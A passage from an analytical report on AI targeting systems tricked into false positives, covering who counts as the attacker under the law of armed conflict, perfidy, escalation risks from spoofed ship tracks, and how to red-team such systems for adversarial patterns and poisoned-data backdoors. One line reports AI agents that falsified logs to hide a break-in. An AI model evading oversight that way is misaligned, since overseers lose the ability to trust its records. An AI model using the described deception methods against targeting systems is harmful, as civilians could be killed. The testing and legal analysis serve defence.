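By this reasoning, Britain's false reports to Germany about where German missiles were landing would not have been an attack even under today's definition, because the people the reports endangered were under British control. The villagers in Kwik's story live under Alpha's occupation, so Beta's deception would probably count as an attack even if many of them were Beta's own citizens.

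A state's duty to protect its own civilians under Article 58 does not justify redirecting a weapon at other civilians, according to CCDCOE's analysis. In another of its examples, a state diverts a missile that threatens its population into a civilian neighbourhood in the enemy's country. Article 58 requires only feasible steps, and under the analysis a step that breaks another rule does not count as feasible. The state therefore has no conflict of duties and has unlawfully attacked civilians.

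### Objections to the foreseeability test

Kwik accepts that it is hard to say how certain harm must be before it is foreseeable. CCDCOE finds little discussion of the standard for deciding what counts as an attack. Some states, including Denmark and the United States, count indirect effects, such as the deaths of patients when a cyber operation on the electricity network cuts off their hospital's power. If harm that remote can be foreseeable, the deployer's later decision to fire may not relieve the deceiver of responsibility.

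The answer can also depend on whether Kwik's test applies to each figurine or to the whole operation. Each figurine may be unlikely to draw fire, so the deceiver could say that it didn't expect any particular villager to die, even if it handed out so many figurines that at least one shooting was almost certain. Judging the whole operation seems more sensible, but Kwik's test doesn't settle this.

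A deceiver usually doesn't know the deployer's model either, and Zhao and colleagues' false stop sign worked far better on some unfamiliar detectors than on others. A deceiver who avoids testing a pattern could claim not to have known what it would do. The word "reasonably" helps because a court can then ask what a careful person would have expected, but the court would still have to decide what such a person could have known about a secret model.

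The most serious objection is that the test may encourage the denials it is supposed to prevent. Kwik wrote for the Lieber Institute that both sides can plausibly deny having had enough control over the weapon to take precautions. His test requires evidence of what the deceiver knew, which the deceiver has, and of why the model fired, which the deployer has. Both have reasons to keep their evidence secret. A deployer that kills civilians through an ordinary software fault could also blame an enemy deception that never happened. The ordinary view requires less evidence, because under it the side whose weapon fired is always the attacker.

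A careless deployer might also use the deception as an excuse. In CCDCOE's example of the state that steers a missile into a neighbourhood on its own territory, the attacker had relied on poor intelligence and had already mistakenly aimed at that neighbourhood. The defending state, unaware of this, only changed where in the neighbourhood the missile landed. Some legal writing and state practice suggest that a careless attacker violates the duty to take precautions only if its carelessness causes harm. On that reading, the attacker might escape responsibility because the defender determined where the missile hit. A deployer that failed to verify a target could similarly argue that the enemy's pattern caused the deaths. This would be less of a problem if each side had to answer for its own breach regardless of what the other did.

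The test might also cover more than Kwik intends. He designed it for deceptions aimed at AI, but a dummy tank in a busy street can foreseeably get civilians killed even if it fools only human observers. Few lawyers would call the person who built it an attacker. Article 58 already limits where the deceiver may put the dummy if the civilians are under the deceiver's control. Kwik notes that a tank crew that obeyed a fake radio order to fire on its own side would be blamed for its stupidity, and he wonders whether people would judge a deceived machine the same way. His best reason for treating the two cases differently, that people can't detect many adversarial patterns, is much weaker for a decoy that anyone can see.

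The test may not fit two kinds of system. In a drone swarm whose members react to one another, neither the deployer nor the deceiver may be able to predict what a false message will do. With decision-support software such as Maven, a person chooses whether to act on the output. Kwik writes in the Lieber Institute article that lawyers may then need to ask whether it was reasonable for the operator to follow the bad advice, and whether the deceiver could foresee that the operator would. Both points would be open to dispute if the operator had spent 20 seconds reviewing the target.

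### What the deployer still owes

Even if the deceiver is the attacker, the deployer keeps some duties. Kwik argues that the deployer must monitor its weapons, intervene if they unexpectedly endanger civilians, and make them resistant to deception. He bases this on the duty of constant care in Article 57 and the duty in Article 58 to protect civilians from the dangers of military operations. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention*, similarly says that the person responsible for an autonomous weapon has the task of watching for and responding to developments that make violations unacceptably more likely.

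If the deployer is the attacker, it also has to verify the target. According to CCDCOE, a mistake is a breach only if the failure goes beyond a simple error of judgement. But a state that honestly believes a target is military may still be in breach if it has not used the means it had to check. By that standard, a deployer with a drone overhead should normally look at a reported launcher before firing at it, unless there is a good reason why it can't.

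It is less certain whether the duty to take precautions includes protecting a weapon against interference. CCDCOE finds nothing in the purpose of Article 57 that rules this out, but acknowledges that no state has explicitly adopted this reading. Kwik cites a later chapter, *Control in Weapons Law* (2021), in which Boothby argues that a state must do everything feasible to make its systems robust against known kinds of cyber interference that would make their use indiscriminate.

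Kwik limits the deployer's responsibility to deceptions that it can foresee and identify, but this leaves open how specific the deployer's knowledge must be. Researchers have known since 2017 that a patterned turtle can pass for a rifle, so a deployer can hardly claim that the general danger is new. It may still be unable to recognise a particular pattern before the first shooting. But if Alpha had kept the guns running the following Friday without finding out why they had killed dozens of civilians, it could no longer have claimed that another massacre was unforeseeable.

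#### Weapons review

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States disagree about whether those that have not joined the Protocol have the same duty. The United States, which has not joined, reviews its weapons under its own rules.

A competent review can miss a backdoor because ordinary tests don't include the trigger. Kwik points out that a deployer could therefore review a poisoned model in good faith, find it reliable and approve it. Kwik would not hold a deployer responsible if it had taken all reasonable steps to protect its data and a very skilled enemy had planted a backdoor anyway.

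He would judge a deployer more harshly if it had recklessly approved a model built from unsafe data. Developers sometimes take public data without checking it, or pay outsiders to label it. He notes that even the Pentagon used gig workers to label images for its drone software. Outsourcing gives a deceiver more ways to get at the data, though it doesn't prove that anyone was reckless. A reviewer should therefore ask who labelled the images and how the developers checked the labels.

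A review also covers only the version the reviewers examined. When Maven's engineers retrained its models overnight to cope with snow in Ukraine, they changed how the software recognised targets. If a state treated the updated software as the same weapon, it could approve a clean model and then field a poisoned one. If it reviewed every update in full before fielding it, it might have to leave soldiers with software it knew was failing during the review. One compromise would be to check each update briefly for tampering before fielding it and review it more fully afterwards.

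A commander may normally trust the result of a review, but Kwik adds that the commander must respond to signs in the field that an enemy has compromised the weapon.

#### A breach by one side does not release the other

Under Article 51, a party must still protect civilians even when its enemy breaks the rules. Human shields are the standard example. If a force illegally places civilians around its headquarters, the attacker must still call off a strike that would kill too many of them. Kwik applies the same principle to deception. Beta's crime with the figurines would not allow Alpha to leave the guns on and blame Beta for the next deaths.

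By the same principle, a deceiver can't excuse putting a pattern on an inhabited building by pointing out that the deployer should have checked its target.

### Perfidy, emblems, uniforms and human shields

Tricking a weapon into killing civilians is nearly the opposite of perfidy. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means gaining the enemy's trust in a legal protection with the intention of betraying it. In the classic case, a soldier gets the enemy to hold fire by pretending to surrender, then opens fire. An induced false positive gets the enemy to shoot instead. The figurines made protected people look like fighters, so Beta did not invite Alpha to trust in any protection.

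Perfidy is more relevant to evasion, and Kwik's view of it seems to have changed. In 2024 Kwik preferred to read the "adversary" in Article 37 as a human being. He argued that machines only carry out their programming, so nobody can deceive them in the legal sense. On his reading, soldiers who wore sunglasses that made an autonomous tank classify them as Red Cross staff would not commit perfidy. They might if a human operator saw the false label and cancelled a strike because of it.

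In June 2026 he took a broader view with Samuel White and Dora Velenczei in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*. They describe a convoy of unmanned vehicles that broadcasts humanitarian codes. The defender's AI classifies it as medical and holds fire, and the convoy then releases armed drones that kill people. The three authors accept that the AI doesn't believe or trust anything, but argue that it has relied on the signal in practice, because the signal caused it to give the protection the law requires. On this functional reading, the attack is perfidy.

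Their main argument is that if the law allowed enemies to exploit a system's respect for medical signals, states would have a reason to build systems that ignore those signals, and real ambulances would lose their protection. The more reliably a system respects the signals, the more easily an enemy can exploit it. This is a strong argument about the purpose of the rule, but Article 37 refers to "confidence" and to leading an adversary "to believe", and a criminal court might hesitate to convict someone on a reading that departs from those words. They also limit their claim to deliberate deception by the people who design or operate the system. The United States and Israel dispute how much harm is necessary for perfidy, so the rule's scope is uncertain even when a human is deceived.

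An induced false positive is still not perfidy under the functional reading, because the deceived machine fires instead of holding back. This reading may support the ordinary view that the deployer is the attacker. White, Kwik and Velenczei treat a machine that stands in for human decision-making as an extension of it. If the machine's restraint counts as the deployer's, the deployer will find it harder to disown the machine's mistaken shot.

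The rules on emblems and uniforms fit no better. They forbid a party to misuse signs such as the red cross, or to wear the enemy's uniform during an attack. In an induced fratricide, the deceiver does nearly the reverse by making the deployer's tank look like one of the deceiver's own. The rules could apply if a deceiver disguised its forces as the deployer's to avoid being shot at, but that would be evasion rather than induced fratricide. A deceiver that uses a digital pattern may also not know which label the pattern produces. Kwik points out that soldiers trying only to hide from a system might unknowingly be labelled "ICRC personnel", which would make it harder to prove they meant to abuse the emblem.

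The ban on human shielding comes closest to covering the apartment block case. Article 51 forbids a party to use the presence or movements of civilians to protect military objectives or to help its operations. A deceiver who draws missiles to an inhabited block protects its tanks by endangering the residents. But shielding normally works because the attacker sees the civilians and holds back, while this deception works only if the attacker doesn't realise they are there. An empty block would work just as well, so it is doubtful that the deceiver is using the residents' presence.

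In Kwik's converse case, imaginary civilians on the roof of a military compound make the deployer hold back as real shields would, but nobody is in danger. Kwik's first instinct is that this isn't shielding, because the rule exists to keep civilians out of danger, though he accepts that others could reasonably disagree. But if commanders learn to suspect that the civilians on their screens are false, they may later fire when the civilians are real.

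## How an induced strike could widen a conflict

An induced false positive could in principle widen a conflict by drawing in a state that had stayed out of it, or by leading the states already fighting to hit targets they had been sparing, such as each other's cities or nuclear forces. Lawyers can spend years deciding whether the deployer or the deceiver was the attacker, but a government whose people have just died has to respond much sooner, and may respond against the wrong party.

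### The escalation argument

The argument has four steps, and each holds only under certain conditions.

1. A deceiver induces a strike on something sensitive, such as a neutral state's ship, an embassy or a radar that warns of nuclear attack. The false report has to concern the right object at the right moment, and it has to get past any second sensor and any reviewer.
2. The victim blames the party that fired. It has to recognise whose weapon it was, which wreckage often reveals, and to find a deliberate attack more believable than a mistake.
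3. The party that fired can't quickly prove that someone deceived it. Either the evidence is missing or secret, or the victim doesn't believe it.
4. The victim retaliates before anyone has established the facts. It needs the means to hit back and a reason not to wait, such as public anger or fear of a second strike.

An attempt widens the war only if every step happens, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in ten produces the strike. The victim then blames the firing side in 80 percent of cases, the firing side fails to clear itself within a few days in 70 percent of those, and the victim hits back during that time in 5 percent of those that remain. An attempt then has a 0.28 percent chance of widening the war, or about 1 in 360. If the two states were already close to war and the victim would hit back half the time, the chance would be about 1 in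 36. A deceiver can wait for such a moment.

In spring 2026, an accidental false report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. During the war with Iran, an analyst at a US special operations headquarters in Hawaii used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with open sources and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI to turn this conclusion into a standard report, which commanders treated like any other, according to a CNN investigation relayed by Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

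One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive, in *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, more cautiously expected a serious diplomatic incident if the boarding had gone ahead. CNN's sources blamed the chatbot rather than deliberate deception, but the chatbot drew partly on open sources, where an enemy can plant false material.

### Discrediting an opponent

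A belligerent may want its opponent's weapon to hit a neutral ship or an ally's embassy, so that the opponent loses that ally or gains an enemy. This is close to Kwik's civilian false positive, but the belligerent mainly wants to influence a foreign government. It risks fairly little, since it is already at war with the opponent.

A party that would gain from the conflict is the first one anyone would suspect, which gives the victim a reason to pause before blaming the deployer. The deception works best when the victim already distrusts the deployer. Iran, for example, would probably have gained from a clash between the United States and China in 2026. If a deceiver had planted the false cargo report and the boarding had turned violent, Beijing might not have believed an American claim of deception, even if it was true.

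### Setting two states against each other

Strategists use the term "catalytic war" for a nuclear war between two powers that a third party provokes. During the Cold War, the main worry was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start an exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. This never happened, and many people considered the idea unworkable. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that catalytic war is becoming more plausible because a group could now try to provoke one without having a nuclear weapon of its own.

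Modern War Institute's *Artificial intelligence, autonomy, and the risk of catalytic nuclear war*, a shorter version of the article, describes a "double-sided" attack, in which the third party deceives each state into thinking the other is responsible. It also sets out three fictional scenarios. In the one closest to an induced false positive, someone floods social media and open-source mapping sites with false satellite images of State A's mobile nuclear launchers on the move. State B can't tell whether the images are real, and its military commanders press for a response, so it strikes first.

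*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes a scenario in which two nuclear states are fighting a limited conventional war, and a third party hacks one side's autonomous weapon and uses it to hit strategic assets that neither side had attacked. This would be harder for an outsider who could only deceive the weapon's sensors, because the weapon would already have to be near those assets with permission to fire.

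The third party also has to stay hidden. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that an aggressor is deterred only if it thinks it might get caught, and warns that AI could make some weapons very hard to trace. Even if it stayed hidden, a state that started a nuclear war between its neighbours could hardly count on escaping the fallout or the economic collapse. A group that doesn't care about its own survival would be harder to deter.

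In the closest real event Johnson offers, a minister reacted to a false report before checking it, but only in words. In 2016 a website reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then exposed the story as fiction. Johnson also accepts that his launcher scenario could end peacefully if software showed that the images were fake or State A reassured State B in private.

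### A false attack warning

A deceiver might not need an initial strike to widen a conflict. If it could make a state's warning system report incoming missiles, and the state believed the report for long enough, the state might fire back at an attack that did not exist. Before the first shot, there would be no wreckage to examine and no other government that could admit a mistake.

How long a state can wait before responding to a warning depends on its plans. A state that can absorb a first strike can wait to see whether anything lands, but one that intends to launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles arrive, may have only minutes. Johnson worries most about states that have weaker command systems or fear for their survival, such as North Korea, Pakistan and India. He notes that at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent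 Soviet attack, even though it had an extensive warning system.

That alarm was an error, not a deception. Johnson thinks an attack on warning satellites and radars would probably be too difficult for less sophisticated groups today, though he expects AI to make such attacks easier. A false warning is therefore the least likely of the three forms, but it also leaves the least time for correction.

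### The warships that weren't there

In February 2021 AIS, the public ship-tracking system, showed nine Swedish warships on manoeuvres in the Baltic. The Swedish navy said the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst, found a pattern in the false messages and searched a global database for it. He found the same pattern in tracks from August 2020 to July 2021 for nearly 100 naval vessels, most of them American or European.

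Bergman could check 15 of the ships, from seven countries, against satellite images taken when they were supposedly passing. The images showed no ship at any of the suspect positions. Images taken while the same ships were broadcasting normally showed a ship every time.

Several ship tracks showed provocations that almost certainly never took place. The destroyer USS Roosevelt appeared four nautical miles inside Russian waters near Kaliningrad, and two Russian warships appeared in Ukrainian and Polish waters. In June 2021 the USS Laboon seemed to sail through the Kerch Strait, which Russia had closed to foreign warships. Bergman said in an interview carried by the radio station KENW (2021) that such a transit was extremely unlikely without a major confrontation.

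On 18 and 19 June 2021, the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen were in dock at Odessa, but AIS ship-tracking data showed them sailing to a naval base in Russian-occupied Crimea. Witnesses and a live webcam quickly disproved the data. Four days later, Defender sailed through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russian forces said they fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path.

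None of the false tracks is known to have drawn fire. A navy that wanted to shoot at one of these ships would have looked for it with radar and found empty water, so there would have been no strike to escalate from. The danger grows when a real ship is nearby. Bergman notes that Defender broadcast its true position during the confrontation. If it had stayed silent, a false track could have shown it closer to shore or making threatening manoeuvres, and both governments would have been arguing about a confrontation that involved a real ship and warning shots.

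Bergman could not establish who made the tracks or why. He suggests they were a test of the technique or an attempt to spread distrust. Anders Puck Nielsen, a Danish naval analyst, told Euronews (2021) that he suspected the tracks were a message to the crews of Defender and Evertsen that someone was ready for them.

More false ships have appeared since. On 17 September 2025 a Chinese fishing boat near Taiwan identified itself as "Russian Warship 532", according to Taiwan News. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, thought China was testing how Taiwan responds to different kinds of incursion.

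In November 2026 an Iranian supertanker called Khat Shekan, Persian for "line breaker", seemed to be the first to sail past the American blockade of Iran's ports since it resumed in July. The ship had no permanent identification number and no earlier voyages, and the tracking site MarineTraffic found no matching vessel in satellite images, according to Proto Thema's *Μυστήριο με το ιρανικό τάνκερ που δήθεν έσπασε τον αμερικανικό αποκλεισμό* (2026). Analysts thought Tehran might be sending a message, but the sender is unknown.

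A day after a spoofed AIS signal posing as an Iranian tanker appeared at Hormuz, President Trump said any Iranian ship that tried to break the blockade would end up "at the bottom of the sea", according to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026). The spoofed ship wasn't there, but a crew with orders to carry out that threat might find a different tanker near the reported position and attack it.

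### Why states often hold back

On 15 November 2022 a missile killed two workers at a grain-drying facility in Przewodów, a Polish village about six kilometres from Ukraine. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Early reports said the missile came from Russia, but President Biden said he would wait for an investigation before blaming any country, according to DW.

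The next day, Poland and the head of NATO said they saw no sign of an intentional attack and that Ukrainian air defences had probably launched the missile (*Poland, NATO find no evidence of intentional Russian missile attack*, The Christian Science Monitor, 2022). President Zelensky at first said the missile was not Ukrainian. Kyiv began to change its position after receiving information from Poland and the United States (OSW, 2022).

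Polish experts later worked out that even Russian launchers in Belarus would have been at least 150 kilometres away and out of range, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Polish investigation concludes Ukrainian air defense missile fell on Polish territory*. The Moscow Times' *Poland says missile that killed 2 in 2022 was Ukrainian* (2023) reported that Poland's justice minister announced the prosecutors' "unequivocal" finding in September 2023 that the missile was Ukrainian. The formal finding took ten months, although an answer good enough to calm the crisis took a day.

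Poland's restraint after a missile hit Przewodów is evidence against the idea that victims retaliate before they know the facts. But the circumstances were favourable. Poland could safely wait, it had the wreckage on its own soil, and the missile turned out to belong to a friendly country. Nobody is known to have arranged the evidence to implicate Russia.

Friendly forces can be even more forgiving. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait's defence ministry reported the incident the same day, according to Janes, and US Central Command thanked Kuwait's forces in a statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Restraint was easy because the two countries were fighting the same enemy and nobody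 had died. A deceiver trying to split an alliance would probably look for a strike with many deaths and a partner that denied responsibility.

A long record of restraint after mistaken strikes is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If 30 mistaken strikes each had a 5 percent chance of starting a war, there would be a 21 percent chance that none of them did. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that the lack of a great-power war during the Cold War reflects successful crisis management, not low risk. Leaders had communication channels built up over decades of crises, and hours rather than seconds to decide. Faster weapons could shorten that time, though the paper accepts that AI may help crisis management as much as it harms it.

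Simulations provide little evidence about how a government would treat an unexplained strike. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) studies language models as decision-makers. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), compared language models with human experts in wargames. A model's choices can't substitute for a cabinet's, and even expert players know that nobody will die if they retaliate.

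### Deception as an excuse

A deployer that killed civilians through its own fault could falsely blame an enemy's deception. The claim is easy to make, and the deployer can cite military secrecy to avoid proving it.

Suppose 100 strikes hit the wrong people, 5 because of deception and 95 through the deployer's own fault. All 5 deceived deployers say they were deceived, and 28 of the other 95 falsely say the same. Only about 15 percent of these claims are true, and a victim who knows this will tend to reject them all. False excuses therefore make escalation more likely after a real deception, because a deployer can no longer clear itself by telling the truth.

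Evidence can restore some trust. If 4 of the 5 deceived deployers could produce convincing records, and only 1 in 20 of the false claimants could fake them, about 74 percent of the documented claims would be true. Making deployers pay compensation whether or not someone deceived them would also help, because they would gain less from inventing a deception.

Bergman warns that someone could use a false ship track to justify an attack. A state that wanted to hit a foreign warship could fake the track itself, fire, and then, if anyone exposed the fake, claim that it was fooled too.

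### What records and incident channels could settle

If the deployer had kept the original image, the model and its logs, investigators could run the image through the model again. If the model again detected a launcher, but no longer did so after they digitally replaced a strange pattern with plain paint, they would have good evidence that the pattern caused the error. They still wouldn't know who put the pattern there. If a dummy launcher or an informant's lie had led to the strike instead, the records would mostly show that people believed the deception.

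The speeds in the table come from the cases above, except for the last row, which is a rough estimate.

| Evidence | What it could settle | What it leaves open | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam or witnesses | Whether the object was really there | Who made the false report | Possibly the same day |
| Public satellite radar | Whether a large ship was there | Short events between images | About every other day over Europe |
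| Wreckage and missile range | Whose weapon it was | Why its crew fired | A day for a first finding at Przewodów, ten months for a formal one |
| Logs, model and original image | Whether software made the error | Who induced it, and whether the records are honest | Hours for the deployer, much longer for outsiders |

Victims have good reason to distrust logs that the deployer controls. The AI agents that broke into the software platform Hugging Face in 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Right after each strike, a deployer could give a neutral party a digital fingerprint of its records, a short code that changes if anyone edits the files. Handing over the fingerprint would reveal no secrets, and it could later prove that nobody had altered the records. It couldn't prove that the deployer had recorded the strike honestly.

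In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American text calls them "SI incidents", from the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reported that neither government had explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or who would run it.

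The experts VOA interviewed mostly discussed other dangers, such as an AI agent that breaks into foreign websites or a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, divided incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A weapon tricked into firing fits neither category well. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. For induced strikes, they would also have to include their armed forces, which have more to hide than companies.

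The channel would link only Washington and Beijing. India and Pakistan, or Russia and NATO, would need their own. A call could deliver the most urgent message within minutes, that the strike was a mistake and the deployer has stopped firing. That might allow enough time for someone to examine the evidence, but the victim would still depend on the deployer to release it. The Pentagon's delay over its Minab report suggests that this could take many months.

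## How to test a system for induced false positives

A test for induced false positives has to measure how often testers can make the system classify a chosen civilian, protected or friendly object as a target, and how often that error gets past fusion and human review and becomes a recommendation to strike. An ordinary accuracy test measures neither, because it only runs the system on a sample of objects and counts the correct labels.

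A single robustness score can hide both missed targets and false positives. In *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks*, Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell (2022) imagine an enemy that paints red stars on its armoured vehicles in peacetime, so that a model trained on photographs of them learns to associate the star with enemy vehicles. In wartime, the enemy leaves the stars off its own vehicles and paints them on civilian ones. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* recommends running a system against known attacks before deployment to measure its robustness quantitatively. If testers averaged the error rates for the unmarked armoured vehicles and the marked civilian ones, a system that was good at finding the armoured vehicles could pass even though it reported most of the civilian ones as targets.

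### Choosing which confusions to test

A system that may encounter 20 kinds of harmless object and has 10 target labels can produce 200 kinds of false positive. Testers can't test them all thoroughly, so they should start with the ones that would do the most harm.

| Real object | False label | Likely result of a strike |
|---|---|---|
| School bus | Missile launcher | Many civilian deaths |
| Marked ambulance | Armoured personnel carrier | Deaths of patients and medical staff |
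| Villager with a bag | Person with a rifle | One or more civilian deaths |
| The deployer's own tank | Enemy tank | Fratricide |
| Neutral state's patrol ship | Enemy warship | Deaths, and possibly a wider war |
| Derelict lorry | Missile launcher | A wasted missile |

The derelict lorry belongs on the list because a deceiver can repeat that trick hundreds of times. Testers can also run a quick digital search to find which of the remaining pairs are easiest to confuse, and add those.

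The direction of the error also matters, because a test in which a personnel carrier passes as an ambulance doesn't measure how often an ambulance passes as a personnel carrier. A confusion matrix, which the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) illustrates, has a row for each real object and a column for each label, so the two errors go into different cells.

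Testers should record the severity of false positives as well as their frequency. If one system misidentifies ten derelict lorries as launchers in 300 trials and another misidentifies two school buses in the same number, the second has the lower error rate but is probably more dangerous. Setting a separate limit for each level of harm keeps minor errors from being traded against serious ones. In a single weighted total, a large enough reduction in missiles wasted on lorries would offset an attack on a school bus.

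### What the attacker knows and can reach

"The attack worked in 5 percent of trials" means little unless the testers state what they knew about the system. An attacker might have any of the following:

- Public models and photographs, but no contact with the deployer's system.
- A chance to watch how the system reacts. Starck and colleagues describe an enemy that sends out different types of vehicle and notes which ones draw a response.
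- A copy of the model, perhaps from a captured drone or a network intrusion.
- Access to the training data.

The testers should also state what the attacker can physically change. Someone who can paint a bus may not be able to transmit a false radar echo beside it.

Giving testers a full copy of the model comes closest to the worst case for printed patterns. If they fail even with that copy, an attacker who knows less will probably fail too. If they succeed, results from tests with less knowledge of the model help show how urgent the problem is. Zhang and colleagues recommended that the Pentagon repeat their experiment on attacker knowledge with the models it uses. To measure false targets, such a study would have to count only labels in the target class.

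Backdoors need a different test, since the testers don't know which trigger to look for. They can plant backdoors of their own in a copy of the training data and count how many the developers' checks find. Finding only 3 of 10 would show that the checks are weak, but even if they find all 10, a more skilful enemy might still get one through.

### Controls and cheap decoys

The infrared study by van Lier and colleagues tested evasion, but its design also suits tests for false targets. The team used footage of nine vehicles, recorded at distances increasing in 500-metre steps, with a visible-light camera by day and an infrared camera by day and night. They trained patterns on some combinations of vehicle, distance, sensor and time of day, and tested them on others. They also compared the infrared pattern with two controls, random noise of the same strength and a shuffled version of the pattern.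 If the random noise had worked equally well, the pattern's design would not have mattered.

A test for false targets needs those controls and a few more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector reports a launcher in these shares of trials:

| What the testers show | Reported as a launcher |
|---|---|
| Ordinary bus | 1% |
| Bus with a random pattern | 3% |
| Bus with a designed pattern | 40% |
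| Cheap dummy launcher | 70% |
| Real launcher | 90% |

The designed pattern has a large effect, and comparison with the random pattern suggests that covering the bus in paint explains little of it. The dummy has an even larger effect. A programme concerned mainly with wasted missiles should therefore deal with dummies first, but one concerned with protecting buses must also address the pattern, because a misidentified bus may have children on board. The test includes a real launcher to identify systems that avoid false reports by reporting almost nothing.

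Testing six pairs at five distances, with three sensors and three levels of attacker knowledge, means 270 combinations, or 4,050 trials if each is run 15 times. Testers can run most of these digitally and save the physical trials for the pairs that look worst, but a digital success doesn't prove that a printed pattern will work outdoors.

### Following the error to a strike recommendation

The next table follows 300 presentations of an altered bus through an imaginary system, next to 300 of the same bus without the alteration.

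| Stage | Altered bus | Unaltered bus |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the system | 300 | 300 |
| Detector reports a launcher | 120 | 3 |
| Second sensor agrees | 30 | 0 |
| Reviewer recommends a strike | 6 | 0 |

The whole system fails in 2 percent of the altered trials. Testers couldn't have predicted this rate from separate tests on ordinary vehicles. If the second sensor wrongly confirms 1 percent of ordinary vehicles, it should have confirmed about one of the 120 false reports. It confirmed 30, so the alteration or the bus itself must have affected both sensors.

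The reviewers must not know which cases the testers have altered, and neither should the person who scores their answers. The test must include real targets, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Reviewers also need their usual screens, time limits and workload. If they normally have one minute per case, giving them ten quiet minutes will produce better results than they would achieve on the job.

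The share of altered cases also affects the results, because people miss rare things more often than common ones. If half the cases are altered, reviewers will soon become suspicious. But if only 1 in 100 is altered, showing them 299 altered cases takes about 29,900 cases in total, or roughly 500 hours at a minute each. Slipping altered cases into ordinary exercises over several months would take less dedicated testing time.

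Testers should keep each reviewer's results separate. If one person out of ten made all six bad recommendations, that person may need more training. If six people made one each, the screen or the procedure is more likely at fault. Testers should also give some of the same cases to a team that works without the software. If that team recommends strikes on just as many buses, keeping the software out of service won't make the passengers safer.

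### How many trials are enough

Suppose a detector misidentifies altered buses 1 percent of the time. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a single failure is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. For 299 trials, this comes to just under 5 percent. If testers run 299 trials and see no failure, they can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 percent. In general, after n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the rate is:

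1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 15 | about 18% |
| 59 | about 5% |
| 299 | about 1% |
| 2,995 | about 0.1% |

If the system fails once, the testers need 473 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim of less than 1 percent. They have to settle on this plan before testing, because anyone who keeps adding trials until the figure looks good will eventually get a good figure by luck.

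The trials must also be independent, and frames from the same video are not. Each of van Lier and colleagues' videos lasted about a minute and contained 1,800 frames. They trained their detector on only every fifteenth frame, because neighbouring frames hardly differ. Even the 120 frames this leaves from each video show one vehicle on one drive in the same weather, so counting them as independent trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. It is safer to count each pass by the vehicle as one trial.

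#### Many kinds of alteration

If testers spread 300 trials evenly over 20 kinds of alteration and see no failures, the upper limit of about 1 percent on the failure rate applies to the average over all 20 kinds. For any one kind, with 15 trials, the limit is about 18 percent. If the testers want to be 95 percent confident that all 20 limits hold at once, each rises to about 33 percent.

An average failure rate below 1 percent can hide one kind of alteration that works much more often. If 19 of the 20 kinds never work and the other works 10 percent of the time, the average is 0.5 percent, but a deceiver who finds the one that works will use it every time. There is about a 21 percent chance that it produces no failures in its 15 trials, and the system then passes with a perfect score. To show that each kind works less than 1 percent of the time, the testers would need 299 trials of each, or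 5,980 in all.

It makes sense to split the work into a search and a measurement. In the search, the testers act as a deceiver would and try many alterations a few times each. They then measure the most successful ones again with new trials, because the best results in a search are partly due to luck. If 20 alterations each work 10 percent of the time and each gets 15 trials, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will succeed 4 or more times, which would suggest a rate of at least 27 percent.

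Finding a serious weakness takes far fewer trials than ruling one out. If an alteration works in 10 of 20 trials, the testers can be 95 percent confident that its true success rate is above 30 percent.

These figures don't cover alterations that nobody tried. Statistics can extend a result to more trials of the same kind, but a deceiver doesn't choose alterations at random from the testers' list. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that models can be sensitive to small changes in their input, which makes it hard to generalise from particular tests. One of its remedies is to supplement physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematical proof. For some models, engineers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the label on a given picture. Such a proof covers even the small changes nobody thought of, but it doesn't help with a dummy launcher or a large poster.

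Testers can at least report how hard they looked. "Four specialists with a copy of the model searched for six weeks and found nothing" is more informative than a percentage alone, though a larger team with more time might still find something.

### What official guidance requires

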